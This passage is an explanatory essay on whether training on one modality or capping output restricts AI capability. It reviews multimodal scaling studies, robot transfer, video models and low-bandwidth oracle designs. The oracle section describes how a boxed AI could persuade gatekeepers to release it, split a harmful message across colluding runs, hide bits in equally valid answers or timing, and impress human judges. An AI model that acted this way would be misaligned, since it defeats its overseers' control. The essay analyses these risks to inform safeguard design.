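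The researchers then tested all the models on text-only questions. Fifteen tests covered general language ability, including knowledge, mathematics, programming and common sense. Another fifteen covered spatial reasoning, such as following directions through a maze described in text. The table gives the average scores, in percent, at the end of training.

| Active weights | Language, with images | Language, blanks | Spatial, with images | Spatial, blanks |
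|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 22.0 | 22.0 | 15.4 | 15.1 |
| 128 million | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 20.7 |
| 340 million | 30.0 | 29.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 590 million | 34.0 | 34.4 | 28.1 | 27.0 |
| 874 million | 37.0 | 36.6 | 30.3 | 29.1 |
| 3 billion | 46.3 | 45.8 | 44.3 | 39.9 |

Models trained with and without images have nearly the same language scores at every size. At 3 billion weights, the model trained with images scored four points higher on a test of social common sense and four points lower on a test of logical reasoning, but differences that large on single tests can arise by chance.

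Larger models were much better at spatial reasoning, whether or not they had seen any images. The largest model trained on blanks beat every smaller model trained on images. Images added 4.4 percentage points at the largest size (44.25% against 39.87%), but the final scores probably overstate the benefit. Wu and colleagues tested the largest pair at 13 checkpoints during training, and the model with images led by an average of only 1.9 points. It was ahead at ten checkpoints and level or very slightly behind at the other three.

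### Which spatial tasks improved

During the training of the largest pair of models, the one trained with images kept a lead in three groups of tasks, averaging 2.9 points in localization (finding or counting objects in a described scene), 3.0 in navigation and 5.2 in planning. The average difference was within 0.6 points of zero for spatial relations, geometry and everyday physical common sense. The tasks that gained require a model to keep track of an arrangement while it changes or while the model searches it. Common-sense questions, such as whether glue or tape will fix a shelf, don't require this, and people have written down many answers to them.

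The planning test was Blocksworld, in which a model has to list, in order, every action needed to build a tower from loose blocks. One illegal move, such as picking up a block with another on top of it, makes the whole answer wrong. The largest model trained on images solved 27.6% of the problems, and its counterpart trained without images solved 21.0%. Their scores were about 67% and 50% on towers of three or four blocks, and 16.6% and 13.0% on towers of five to twelve.

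The two models also failed in different ways. The model trained on blanks often made legal moves but stopped before finishing the tower. In one ten-block problem, it placed three blocks and ended its answer, while the model trained on images listed all 18 actions correctly. But the model trained on images broke the rules about twice as often, usually by trying to pick up a covered block. Training on images seems to have helped the model keep track of the goal, but not learn the rules for moving blocks.

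Blocksworld scores were very unstable. The model trained on blanks went from 5.9% to 21.0% between the last two tests, so the final gap of 6.6 points could easily have been 2 or 16. The model with images led in 12 of the 13 tests, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

### What the padding test leaves open

The models trained on blank images were still trained on millions of captions describing pictures. The experiment therefore shows how much pixels add to captions, and a developer who also removed the captions might lose more capability. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the researchers trained each one only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary with different random starting points.

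LeCun would also object that the models were trained only to predict text, with the images serving as context, whereas he thinks a child learns by predicting what it will see next. Tong and colleagues' networks did learn to produce pictures, and their text predictions hardly changed either. But those networks were also small, and learning to remove noise from a picture is not the kind of prediction LeCun has in mind.

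In their earlier scaling study, Wu and colleagues compared mixed models with models trained on text alone, which removed the captions as well as the pictures. The table shows their estimates for the largest share of multimodal data and for two smaller shares. The first column counts both pictures and their accompanying text.

| Multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens | Extra computing if simply added | Extra computing needed to match text-only loss |
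|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 20% | 9.8% |
| 30 | 30% | 16.9% |

The last column is always smaller than the middle one, so the multimodal documents must have taught the models something useful for ordinary text. Many of these documents are web pages containing ordinary prose, and the padding experiment suggests that the benefit came from the words, since the pictures made no difference to the same measure there. If so, a developer could keep the prose and delete the pictures to save computing. But the estimates come from fitted curves that assume the best model size for each budget, so they may not hold for a model whose size is already fixed.

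On that study's spatial puzzles, the largest mixed model scored 41.4% at the end of training and the text-only model scored 36.0%. But the text-only model had scored 40.3% on the previous test, so this gap is as uncertain as the one in Blocksworld.

### What a model learns about the visible world from text

Removing images reduces a model's capability so little partly because text contains a lot of information about how things look. Language models can write programs that draw objects and whole scenes. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which a vision model trained on such drawings also worked on real photographs.

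Han and colleagues studied which kinds of text this visual ability comes from. They trained more than 100 language models on different mixtures of text, then connected each one to an already trained image network through a small translating layer. They trained the layer on a million captioned pictures, then trained the language model on 3.5 million examples of instructions and answers, about two million of which included a picture. They tested each model on 16 sets of questions about images. Since they added vision to all the models in the same way, differences in the scores should reflect what each had learned from text.

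Text describing the visible world helped, but a small amount was enough. Reasoning-heavy text, such as code, mathematics and academic papers, kept helping until it made up about three quarters of the total. The best mixture tested contained about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. It scored 32.7%, against 30.7% for the worst, so the choice of text mattered only modestly. In a larger test, with models of 7 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens, a mixture with more reasoning text scored 38.6% and one chosen to suit language tests scored 37.3%.

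The researchers distinguish visual reasoning, such as solving a science problem from a diagram, from perception, such as reading a label or noticing a small object. More reasoning text improved visual reasoning by similar amounts with three different image networks, which suggests that the ability resides in the language model. Perception depended much more on the choice of image network and on the visual examples used in the second stage. No specific type of text reliably improved perception, although a broad sample of the web did best, especially for small objects.

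Some of the apparent visual reasoning may be guesswork. Han and colleagues show that models can answer questions from their wording alone, and a model that reasons better should also be better at this. They also asked the models to explain their answers and had another language model judge the explanations. Raising the share of code reasoning from zero to 100% increased the proportion of logically sound explanations from 4.5% to 9.5%, but over 90% were still unsound. All the runs used the same random starting point, so small differences between mixtures may not replicate.

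For a rule against training on images, how easily a model can learn to use images in a second stage matters more than which training mixture works best. Somebody can add vision to a text-only model by attaching an image network and training the two together for a short time. Similarly, talkie learned to repair software from examples it saw after pretraining. A model given vision this way may see less well than one trained on images from the start, but it could already reason before the image training.

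### Do language and vision models end up with the same picture of the world?

A more radical reason why images might not matter is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks grow and learn from more data, their internal representations of the world converge, whatever modality they learn from. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Text and images would be two shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner could work out the world from either. If this is right, withholding images from a model only delays what it will learn.

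To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, a vision model finds the ten others that it represents most similarly, and a language model does the same for the captions. If $V_i$ and $T_i$ are the two sets of neighbors for item $i$, the alignment score is the average share that they have in common:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|V_i \cap T_i|}{k}, \qquad k = 10,\; n = 1{,}024$$

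Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues found scores well above this, and better language models scored higher, even though they were trained without images.

Koepke and colleagues think the test is too easy. A set of 1,024 pictures may include only a handful of cars, so both models match a car to the same few pictures because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, the vision model matches it to a car at the same angle, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. Both matches are sensible, but they are different items. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger collection, so its size alone doesn't explain the fall. When the researchers let the number of neighbors grow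 with the collection, the agreement between vision and language held steady. The two kinds of model represent broad categories similarly but arrange the details differently.

Longer captions improved agreement between language and vision models only until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, and agreement was still well below the level for two vision models. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones, though much better at science questions and logic, were less closely aligned with vision than expected from the original trend.

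Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend does continue for newer language models when the captions are accurate and informative. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between a model's alignment with vision and its score on a broad test of knowledge was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 after they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clean wording seems to matter more than length. However, they used 1,024 items and ten neighbors, as Huh and colleagues had, so their result concerns the broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues already accept. Their highest alignment scores between a vision model and a language model were a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same modality.

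Herbst and colleagues found that models more closely aligned with vision models tended to do better on questions about world knowledge and science, but alignment did not correlate significantly with scores on a test of school mathematics. A model can evidently become good at mathematics without describing the world more like a vision model does.

According to *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), studies of this kind also generally don't correct for noise in the captions, and language models differ in how consistently they represent several captions of the same scene. This consistency changes with size, so a larger model could score higher just because its representations vary less with wording.

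Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) go further in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, arguing that growth will never close the gap because pictures and words carry different information. In one of their examples, a language model gives two captions about a small bird on a branch a similarity of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while a vision model gives the photographs a similarity of −0.06.

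The researchers also tested analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". A model passes if its representation of France, minus that of Paris, plus that of London, is close to that of the UK. For vision models, the researchers represented each concept by averaging the representations of several photographs of it. Every text model had the right answer among its ten nearest more than 75% of the time, while no vision model reached 45%. This is good evidence that the two kinds of model organize concepts differently, but weaker evidence that text-only models lack something, since the vision models did worse and a photograph can't show the relation between a country and its capital.

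The difference matters in practice when developers join a vision model to a language model, because knowing from text what a zebra looks like doesn't automatically let the combined model recognize one. Gideoni and colleagues found that such a model can fail to recognize a concept that both halves know if the paired examples used to join them didn't include it. In the CLEVR experiment, knowledge of colors similarly didn't carry over between answering questions and drawing.

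The strong form of the hypothesis therefore looks wrong, at least for current models. A text-only model has a good outline of the visible world but lacks much of the detail. None of these studies shows that it needs that detail to be good at law, programming or planning a project.

### Learning from pictures of pages

The best evidence that training on images can improve a model's performance on purely written tests comes from a study that used pictures of pages. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training models on the same collection of scientific papers and books in PDF form. In one version, software extracted the text, as developers normally do, which produced about 80 billion tokens. In the other, the models received pictures of the pages, which came to about 20 billion tokens after the researchers removed the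 blank areas. An image network that had already been trained turned each patch of a page into a list of numbers, and the model had to pick out the next patch from among many others. Both versions also included the same ordinary text, and all models then went through the same fine-tuning.

The researchers tried this with four existing models on four written tests, and the version with page images did better in all 16 comparisons. These are the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

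| Starting model | Before further training | Extracted text | Page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 77.8 | 76.2 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 27.5 | 30.2 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 39.7 | 43.9 | 47.1 |

The differences are modest. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so three points is about six questions. The extracted text slightly lowered both Qwen models' scores, so it is a weak baseline. But 16 wins in 16 comparisons would be surprising if the images made no difference.

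This result can be reconciled with the padding experiment, where pictures left general language scores unchanged, because the page images are mostly pictures of words. The models were still trained on text, only in another format. The images also preserve equations, tables and diagrams that text extraction garbles or drops. Zhang and colleagues found that the advantage was largest on test material with many of these elements and disappeared on material that was mainly prose. The most likely explanation is that the models learned more science because their training data contained more of it. Better text extraction might achieve some of the same gain.

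The training objectives also differed, because these models had to predict the images, as LeCun recommends, and those in the padding experiment didn't. Zhang and colleagues didn't try photographs or video, so they can't say whether this would work with them. They also started from models already trained on an enormous amount of text, and they present their method as an addition to text training. This evidence suggests that a developer limited to text would lose some knowledge that scientists publish in figures.

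### Very capable models that see badly

General capability doesn't seem to depend on good vision, since the most capable models still see poorly in some ways. Gideoni and colleagues list several simple tasks on which people outperform models that combine vision and language. These models have trouble recognizing visual analogies, telling whether two circles overlap, and matching pictures to captions that are worded alike but mean different things. They also miscount the legs of a three-legged chicken, apparently because chickens normally have two.

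These examples of models misreading pictures that a child could describe come from tests published between 2022 and 2025. We can't tell from them how often current models misread pictures in ordinary use, but according to Gideoni and colleagues, even very capable models still make such mistakes.

They suggest that these mistakes arise because the models have difficulty translating between their visual and verbal representations. Models whose vision and language halves were better aligned made fewer such mistakes, though this is only a correlation. The explanation also fits Han and colleagues' finding that perception depends mostly on the image network and the visual examples.

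This makes it hard to limit general capability by withholding images from training. Doing so would mostly weaken perception, and very capable models have become strong at much else despite already being weak at perception.

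## Do skills carry over between video, games and robots?

A rule limiting each model to one modality would also have to cover actions, such as button presses in a game or the movements of a robot's joints. DeepMind's 2022 model Gato was an early test of whether skills learned from such different kinds of data help each other.

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a network with 1.2 billion weights. The researchers turned every kind of data into tokens. For joint movements, they divided the range of each movement into 1,024 steps and gave each step its own token. Gato learned to predict the next word or action, and it received images but never had to predict them. To run it on a task, the researchers showed it part of a successful demonstration, then gave it each new observation and carried out the action it produced.

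About 85% of Gato's training data came from games, simulations and a robot arm. Most of these examples were recordings of specialist programs that had each learned one task by trial and error, and Gato learned to imitate them. On more than 450 of its 604 tasks, Gato reached at least half the specialist's score, on a scale where random play counts as zero. It beat the average person at 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so at 44. Reed and colleagues take this as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. The result also suggests that the other tasks used capacity that Atari needed.

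### Transfer, or a folder of separate skills?

To test whether Gato's training helped with new tasks, the researchers left four tasks out of it. They then fine-tuned smaller versions of the network, with 364 million weights, on a few demonstrations of each task. The versions differed in what they had learned beforehand.

| New task | Best preparation | Effect of text and images alone |
|---|---|---|
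| Swinging up a pole on a cart | All the data | None |
| Assembly with a simulated robot | All the data, slightly ahead of similar tasks only | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Similar tasks, with no gain from the rest | Helpful |
| Boxing on Atari | No preparation at all | Worse than none |

Even practice on other Atari games didn't help with boxing, perhaps because boxing looks so different on screen.

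A test on a real robot arm went better. Gato had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took under three hours to record. It succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. The skill clearly transferred, but the two tasks were nearly the same.

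The forum post *gato as the dawn of early agi* started a long argument over these results. One commenter, a machine-learning researcher, called the transfer results "mostly or entirely negative" and compared Gato to a folder of separate models, where prompting it amounts to picking a file. They thought a fair test would fine-tune whichever specialist was closest to the new task, which would also avoid having to train Gato. Others replied that the specialist often isn't available, because the demonstrations may come from people or from a program that relies on information only a simulator can provide. The original poster was not surprised to see little transfer in such a small model and expected it to appear with more tasks and weights.

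In *Gato's Generalisation*, Sourbut (2022) sided mostly with the sceptic. Separate networks of about a million weights had learned individual Atari games years earlier, without demonstrations. Sourbut guessed that Gato recognizes a task from the format of its input and then switches to a skill it learned more or less separately.

Gato's results include some evidence of transfer. On two of the four tasks, training on everything beat training on similar tasks alone. Training on only text and images didn't help on those two, so the benefit probably came from other games and simulations. But four tasks is a small sample, and the results give no evidence that learning to chat made Gato better at stacking blocks.

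### From one robot to another

In 2023 a collaboration led by Google DeepMind pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. At laboratories with little data, a network trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than their existing methods. On robots with plenty of data, the same network did no better than one trained only on that robot's data. A much larger network did better, which supports the view that a small model lacks the capacity to learn from all the data.

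The larger network was a vision-language-action model, which is a model trained on text and pictures from the web and then fine-tuned to output robot movements. RT-2, another such model from earlier that year, succeeded at 62% of tasks with unfamiliar objects, settings or instructions, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which didn't start from a vision-language model. The web data helped RT-2 recognize objects and understand requests, but the robot learned no new movements from it.

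### From human hands to robot arms

People are much cheaper to record than robots. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) treated a person as one more type of robot. Volunteers did household jobs while wearing a camera on the head and sometimes one on each wrist. Software tracked 17 points on each hand and converted the palm's movement into movement of a robot's gripper. The researchers then fine-tuned a model from the company Physical Intelligence on equal shares of human and robot data. In each task, the robot data covered a similar job, and only the human data showed the new situation.

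| Task | Shown only by people | Human data | Score, robot data only | Score, robot and human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | An unfamiliar home | 3 hours | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | An unfamiliar home | 3 hours | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 3 hours | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by color | 5 hours | 57% | 78% |

A few hours were enough only because the model had already been trained on a wide variety of robot data. The researchers repeated the experiment with models trained on different fractions of the company's combinations of tasks and settings. At zero and 25%, the human recordings didn't help. At 50%, they didn't help with the dresser and may have done harm. They clearly helped at 75%, and helped more when the earlier training included other types of robot. These are fractions of one company's collection, so another laboratory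 can't use them to work out how many hours it would need.

The experiment also bears on the argument about Gato. Kareer and colleagues plotted the model's internal numbers for human and robot recordings. Without the robot pretraining, the two kinds of recording formed separate clusters, which overlapped more as that pretraining became more varied. A model may therefore store skills separately at first and share them only after enough varied training. Such plots reduce thousands of numbers to two dimensions, so they are only suggestive.

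The body that produced the data still matters. On the table-clearing task, the human data and 7.45 hours of data from a different robot arm both improved on the baseline, but neither was as good as data from the robot itself. In a direct comparison, human data gave a score of 25%, compared with 65% for data from the same robot.

Much larger amounts of human video have brought smaller gains. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept about 350 hours of robot data fixed and increased the human data from 1% to 100% of roughly 1,850 hours. It tested two designs, one built on a vision-language model and one on a video generator that predicts future frames along with the robot's movements. On recordings from a real two-armed robot, the error in predicting wrist movements fell by 20.2% in the first design and 18.8% in the second. Predictions of finger movements didn't consistently improve,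 and Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because human and robot hands differ too much and finger tracking is too inaccurate.

They also fine-tuned both models for simulated kitchen tasks. Success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% in one and from 39.6% to 45.4% in the other. At 240 trials per model, that is 13 or 14 more successes with a hundred times as much human video, and chance could explain a good part of the increase.

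All of these gains came from transfer between bodies doing similar things with similar objects. The experiments measured only robot tasks, so they can't show whether a model that learns to sort eggs also gets better at tasks that don't involve hands.

### Can a video model become a general one?

People have filmed almost as many activities as they have written about, so training on video might produce general models, as training on text has. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* that this is starting to happen, at least for vision. "Zero-shot" means that the model gets an instruction but no examples of the task and no training for it. The Google DeepMind researchers gave the company's video generator, Veo 3, a starting picture and a written request, and it produced an eight-second video. In one task, the picture showed a maze, and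 they asked for a red circle to slide along the white path to a green circle.

Researchers tested Veo 3 on 62 tasks, twelve times each, and judged the results themselves, then measured seven tasks more strictly. Given ten attempts, Veo 3 solved 78% of 5×5 mazes, while Veo 2, released only months earlier, solved 14%. Veo 3 scored 0.77 at tracing the edges of objects, against 0.90 for the best specialist model. It completed visual analogies that involved a change of color or size. On analogies that involved a reflection or rotation, it did worse than random guessing among three options, so its errors were systematic. It also failed to plan how to get a sofa through a small door.

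Nobody outside Google can check what Veo's training data contained, so some of these tasks may have been less new to it than they seem. To get around this, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in a follow-up called *Video models are in-context learners*, invented a task in which the model had to scramble a picture's colors according to an arbitrary rule. With only a written description of the rule, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 did about as badly as if it had left the picture unchanged. Adding one worked example reduced the error in 31 of the 32 prompt layouts tested for still pictures, and four examples usually reduced it further. Language models learn from examples in the prompt in a similar way.

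Examples helped less with reasoning puzzles than with standard vision tasks. Sometimes they made results worse because the model mixed up parts of different examples. Hochlehnert and colleagues say these models are still worse than specialists.

Models in other tests were also better at making pictures than at reasoning with them. In *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), the older video generator Kling 1.6 scored 77.0% for visual quality but reached the correct result in only 1.6% of cases. *ViGoR-Bench* calls this an "Illusion of Reasoning".

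*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this by training a video model on a million short clips of 100 kinds of puzzle, which software generated together with their solutions. The model improved on kinds of puzzle it had never seen, as well as on new examples of familiar ones, but both improvements leveled off well below human performance. The next version of the project, *VBVR-Pro* (2026), acknowledges that such training had carried over only weakly to other visual reasoning tests. It tripled the number of kinds of puzzle to 300, on the theory that variety matters more than quantity, as it seems to with robots.

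Part of the difficulty may lie in how these models work. A typical video generator denoises all the frames together, and according to *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026), most of the reasoning happens across the denoising steps. In a maze, the early steps show several possible routes at once, and later steps drop the bad ones. The model therefore commits to the whole video together and can't finish one move before starting on the next. This differs from the account of Wiedemer and colleagues, who compare the frames of a video to the written steps of a language model, with each frame moving the solution forward.

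Developers can get around this by generating a short video, then starting another from its last frame. *Memento* (2026) reports that this helps with mazes, where the picture shows how much of the maze has been solved. It doesn't help when the model has to remember something the last frame doesn't show, whereas a language model can write that information down.

### How much of a video model is language?

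Video generators rely on language as well as visual data. Developers usually train them on captioned clips, and a text encoder, a network already trained on language, turns the user's request into numbers that guide the video. In many commercial systems, a language model first rewrites the request in more detail.

The rewriter can solve a task itself, and Wiedemer and colleagues say it probably solved the Sudoku puzzles in their study. For mazes and a few other key tasks, they checked that a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, couldn't reliably find the answer from the picture alone.

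Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) report in *Thinking with Video* that OpenAI's Sora 2 spoke the correct answer to 98.9% of a set of school arithmetic problems. For 115 problems from various written tests that it had answered correctly, the working it wrote on screen was fully correct in only 14% of cases and illegible or wrong in 43%. The researchers couldn't switch off any prompt rewriter inside Sora 2, so they tested another video model, Wan 2.5, which lets users do so. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the last frame.

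| Test | With rewriter | Without rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 78.4 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.1 | 0.0 |
| College questions with pictures (MMMU) | 47.0 | 2.0 |

Almost all of Wan's apparent ability at arithmetic therefore came from a language model. Sora's probably did too, though this is inferred from Wan, a different system. A language model does not seem to explain the results on visual puzzles. On a set of geometric puzzles, such as judging where a reflected ray would land, Sora 2 got 40% right and GPT-5 got 30%.

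*Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison, between a video model and a language model of similar size, each fine-tuned through a small number of added weights. The language model received every puzzle as text. The video model received it as a picture, with the same neutral text every time, so no rewriter could help. On ARC-AGI, a test in which a model works out the rule behind a few colored grids and applies it to a new one, the video model solved 16.75% and the language model 8%. After 100 examples of drawing a route between two points, the video model connected them 87% of the time and the language model 20.5%. The video model also did better at four of five games. The exception was chess, probably because the language model had trained on so much text about it.

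These results show that training on video can teach a model skills that help with puzzles that were never filmed. However, all the puzzles were grids, which suit a model that works with pictures. The video model had also first learned from captioned clips, so its training involved language even though the neutral text removed language from the test.

### Would a one-modality system stay narrow?

None of these experiments used a large model trained on video without any language, and Hochlehnert and colleagues leave open whether such a model would learn from examples in its prompt. Deleting the captions would not be enough to make one, because ordinary video is full of speech, subtitles, street signs and lecture slides, and models can learn science from pictures of pages. A rule that allowed only video would let in a good deal of language unless someone also removed all of it. A model trained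 on what remained might be narrow, but the best evidence for this is that Wan 2.5 failed at written questions, which it had not been trained to answer.

If a system is strong in text, weak physical skill limits only the physical work it must do itself. In Kareer and colleagues' robot, better planning couldn't make up for poor control of the arm. The robot's model first writes the next step in words and then turns it into movement. When the researchers used human data to improve only the writing step, the robot misinterpreted its own instructions. Told to pick up a spice bottle, it sometimes reached for one that was already on the tray.

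But a text model doesn't need a robot arm to break into a computer network, and it can leave physical work to a specialist robot model or to a person. For example, a chatbot could talk a novice through making a pathogen.

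## How much does a cap on output restrict what a system can do?

A novice would need pages of instructions to make a pathogen, and a system that is allowed to answer only "yes" or "no" can't write them out. A cap on output therefore looks like a more direct safeguard than a limit on training, because it applies whatever the model has learned. Its effect depends on how many bits the system outputs in total and on what people and machines do with them.

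### Counting the bits

A choice among $n$ answers carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so an oracle with 1,024 possible answers conveys up to ten bits per question, or 10,000 bits over a thousand questions. Computers normally store English at eight bits per character, so 10,000 bits is about 250 words. English is so predictable that ideal compression would need only about one bit per character, and the same 10,000 bits could then hold about 2,000 words. A cap on each answer therefore limits total output only if the operator also limits the number of questions.

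Engineers who build communication aids routinely calculate how much information a user can convey per second. A P300 speller lets a paralyzed person pick one of 36 flashing symbols by detecting the brain's response when the right one lights up. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* puts each choice at $\log_2 36 \approx 5.17$ bits and the shortest possible time per choice at 1.5 to 3 seconds. The speller can therefore convey at most 1.7 to 3.4 bits per second. Doubling the number of symbols would add only one bit per choice.

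The formula gives a maximum. If the right answer is "no" 99 times out of 100, an honest answer conveys only 0.08 bits on average. When questions have just one correct answer, a system can add a message of its own only by getting some answers wrong. Long answers offer many choices between equally good options, and those choices can carry a message even when a computer has checked the answer. An author with two equally valid ways to write each line of a 17-million-line proof could hide about two megabytes in it without introducing an error.

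The list of permitted answers can also understate how much information the system sends. If the system can reply at any second within a minute, the timing adds $\log_2 60 \approx 5.9$ bits to a one-bit answer, and silence works as a third answer. An operator can prevent both by releasing every answer at a fixed time and treating silence as "no".

### An oracle that picks from a list

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke turned the cap into a full design, the low-bandwidth oracle. The operators write a question and a short list of permitted answers, and the oracle picks one. An automatic procedure then checks how good the answer was and gives the oracle a reward, a number it is built to maximize. The operators then end the run, called an episode, and start afresh for the next question.

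An oracle that can only choose from a short list of answers has no room to offer a bribe or make an argument. Free conversation leaves room for both. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played the boxed AI in role-playing experiments and talked the human gatekeeper into releasing it in three of five attempts. Because the oracle runs in single episodes, it has nothing to gain from giving a worse answer now to influence a later question. The reward is also automatic, so the oracle can't earn more by flattering a judge.

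The design needs several assumptions that are hard to verify. The oracle must pursue only its reward in the current episode, but training a neural network with a reward doesn't guarantee that it ends up pursuing that reward. Every answer on the list must be safe in itself and unable to corrupt the automatic check. The operators must also be careful about combining runs. Suppose they want a ten-bit answer and get five bits from each of two oracles. If they can check the first half by itself, they can reward and shut down the first oracle before starting the second. If they can check only the whole answer, each oracle can supply half of a harmful message, and both benefit if that message gets them released.

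The most suitable questions therefore break into small parts that somebody can check one at a time. For example, if the question is which of 1,024 compounds to test next, a laboratory can measure the result before anyone asks again. Asking for the combination of a safe is unsuitable, because nobody can tell whether the first two digits are right until they have entered the rest.

Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to put to such oracles. Armstrong's example was choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund, which takes about 20 bits. The operators compare the oracle's choice with a project picked at random, and reward the oracle if they judge after a year that its choice did better. This weakens the design's protection, because a year is a long episode and people judge the results. An oracle could earn its reward by choosing whichever team is best at impressing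 judges.

Even very short answers can mislead. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* expects that limiting an oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would greatly slow any attempt to manipulate people. Letting it give a probability to three significant figures would raise the information in each answer from 1.6 bits to about ten, though people might then need fewer follow-up questions. Under either limit, the oracle could still steer people through what its answers recommend. The paper rates limits on input as even less useful, because a very intelligent system could infer a great deal from the questions, and the people asking couldn't tell how much they had revealed.

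Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, does not need a short list of answers. A random process occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and the oracle can earn a reward only on those occasions. An automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the hidden prediction against it. The oracle then has no reason to manipulate its readers, because it earns nothing from answers that people read. This works for forecasts, but each forecast describes a world in which nobody read it, and that world may differ from the one its readers live in. A commenter on Armstrong's post described a further danger in long answers. If a hostile AI arose in that other world, an accurate prediction of a future document could reproduce text that the AI had written to influence people in the present.

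### Steering through a narrow channel

Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a process in a desired state, sets firm limits on what a few bits can achieve. For example, suppose a dial with eight positions stops at random, and a controller is meant to set it to zero but can only leave it alone or give it half a turn. The controller can always bring the dial into the same half, which leaves four possible positions, and no strategy leaves fewer.

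W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who studied self-regulating machines, generalized this in 1956 as the law of requisite variety. Suppose that a disturbance can take $D$ forms and the controller has $R$ responses. Suppose also that the same response to two different disturbances always produces two different results. The number of possible results, $O$, then can't fall below $D/R$. In bits,

$$\log_2 O \ge \log_2 D - \log_2 R$$

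which for the dial is $3 - 1 = 2$ bits, or four positions. The law bounds how narrowly a controller can confine the results when the disturbances vary. It doesn't cover a button that returns the dial to zero from any position, because that response gives the same result whatever the disturbance was.

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a bound that does cover such buttons in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They measured uncertainty about a process by its entropy, $H$, which is $\log_2 n$ for $n$ equally likely states. For a single action,

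$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

The left side is how much a controller that reacts to the process can reduce the entropy. $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction possible with an action chosen without observing the process. $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits that the controller's state $C$ contains about the process's state $X$. Each of these bits allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction, as Touchette and Lloyd explain in a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*.

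Turning the dial blindly leaves all eight positions equally likely, so $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is zero. Knowing which half the dial is in gives the controller one bit of information, which lets it reduce the entropy from three bits to two. With the reset button, $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ rises to three bits, so a controller that knows nothing about the dial's position can reduce the entropy to zero.

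The bound concerns what a controller knows, so applying it to an output cap takes an extra step. If an AI must act through one of $n$ messages, the message can contain at most $\log_2 n$ bits about the situation, however much more the model knows. So even a brilliant model with a one-bit channel can improve on a blind action by at most one bit per message. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to a wider class of cost functions. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) also mentions results for repeated actions on physical systems.

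However, entropy is a poor measure of harm. A switch that is certain to be at "safe" has zero entropy, and so does one that is certain to be at "fire". Moving the switch from one to the other doesn't change its entropy, so Touchette and Lloyd's theorem doesn't limit that move.

The data-rate theorem, which several groups of engineers proved around the turn of the century, covers processes that run away unless someone keeps correcting them. A broom balanced on a hand is a familiar example. In the simplest case, the error doubles at every step:

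$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t + w_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the error, $u_t$ is the correction and $w_t$ is a new disturbance. Suppose the controller knows that the error lies within a range one centimeter wide. After one step, the doubling widens that range to two centimeters. One bit can specify which half of the range contains the error, which narrows it back to one centimeter. But new disturbances also widen the range, so the controller needs more than one bit per step. If the error grows by a factor of $a$ at each step, with $a$ greater than 1, the controller needs more than $\log_2 a$ bits per step.

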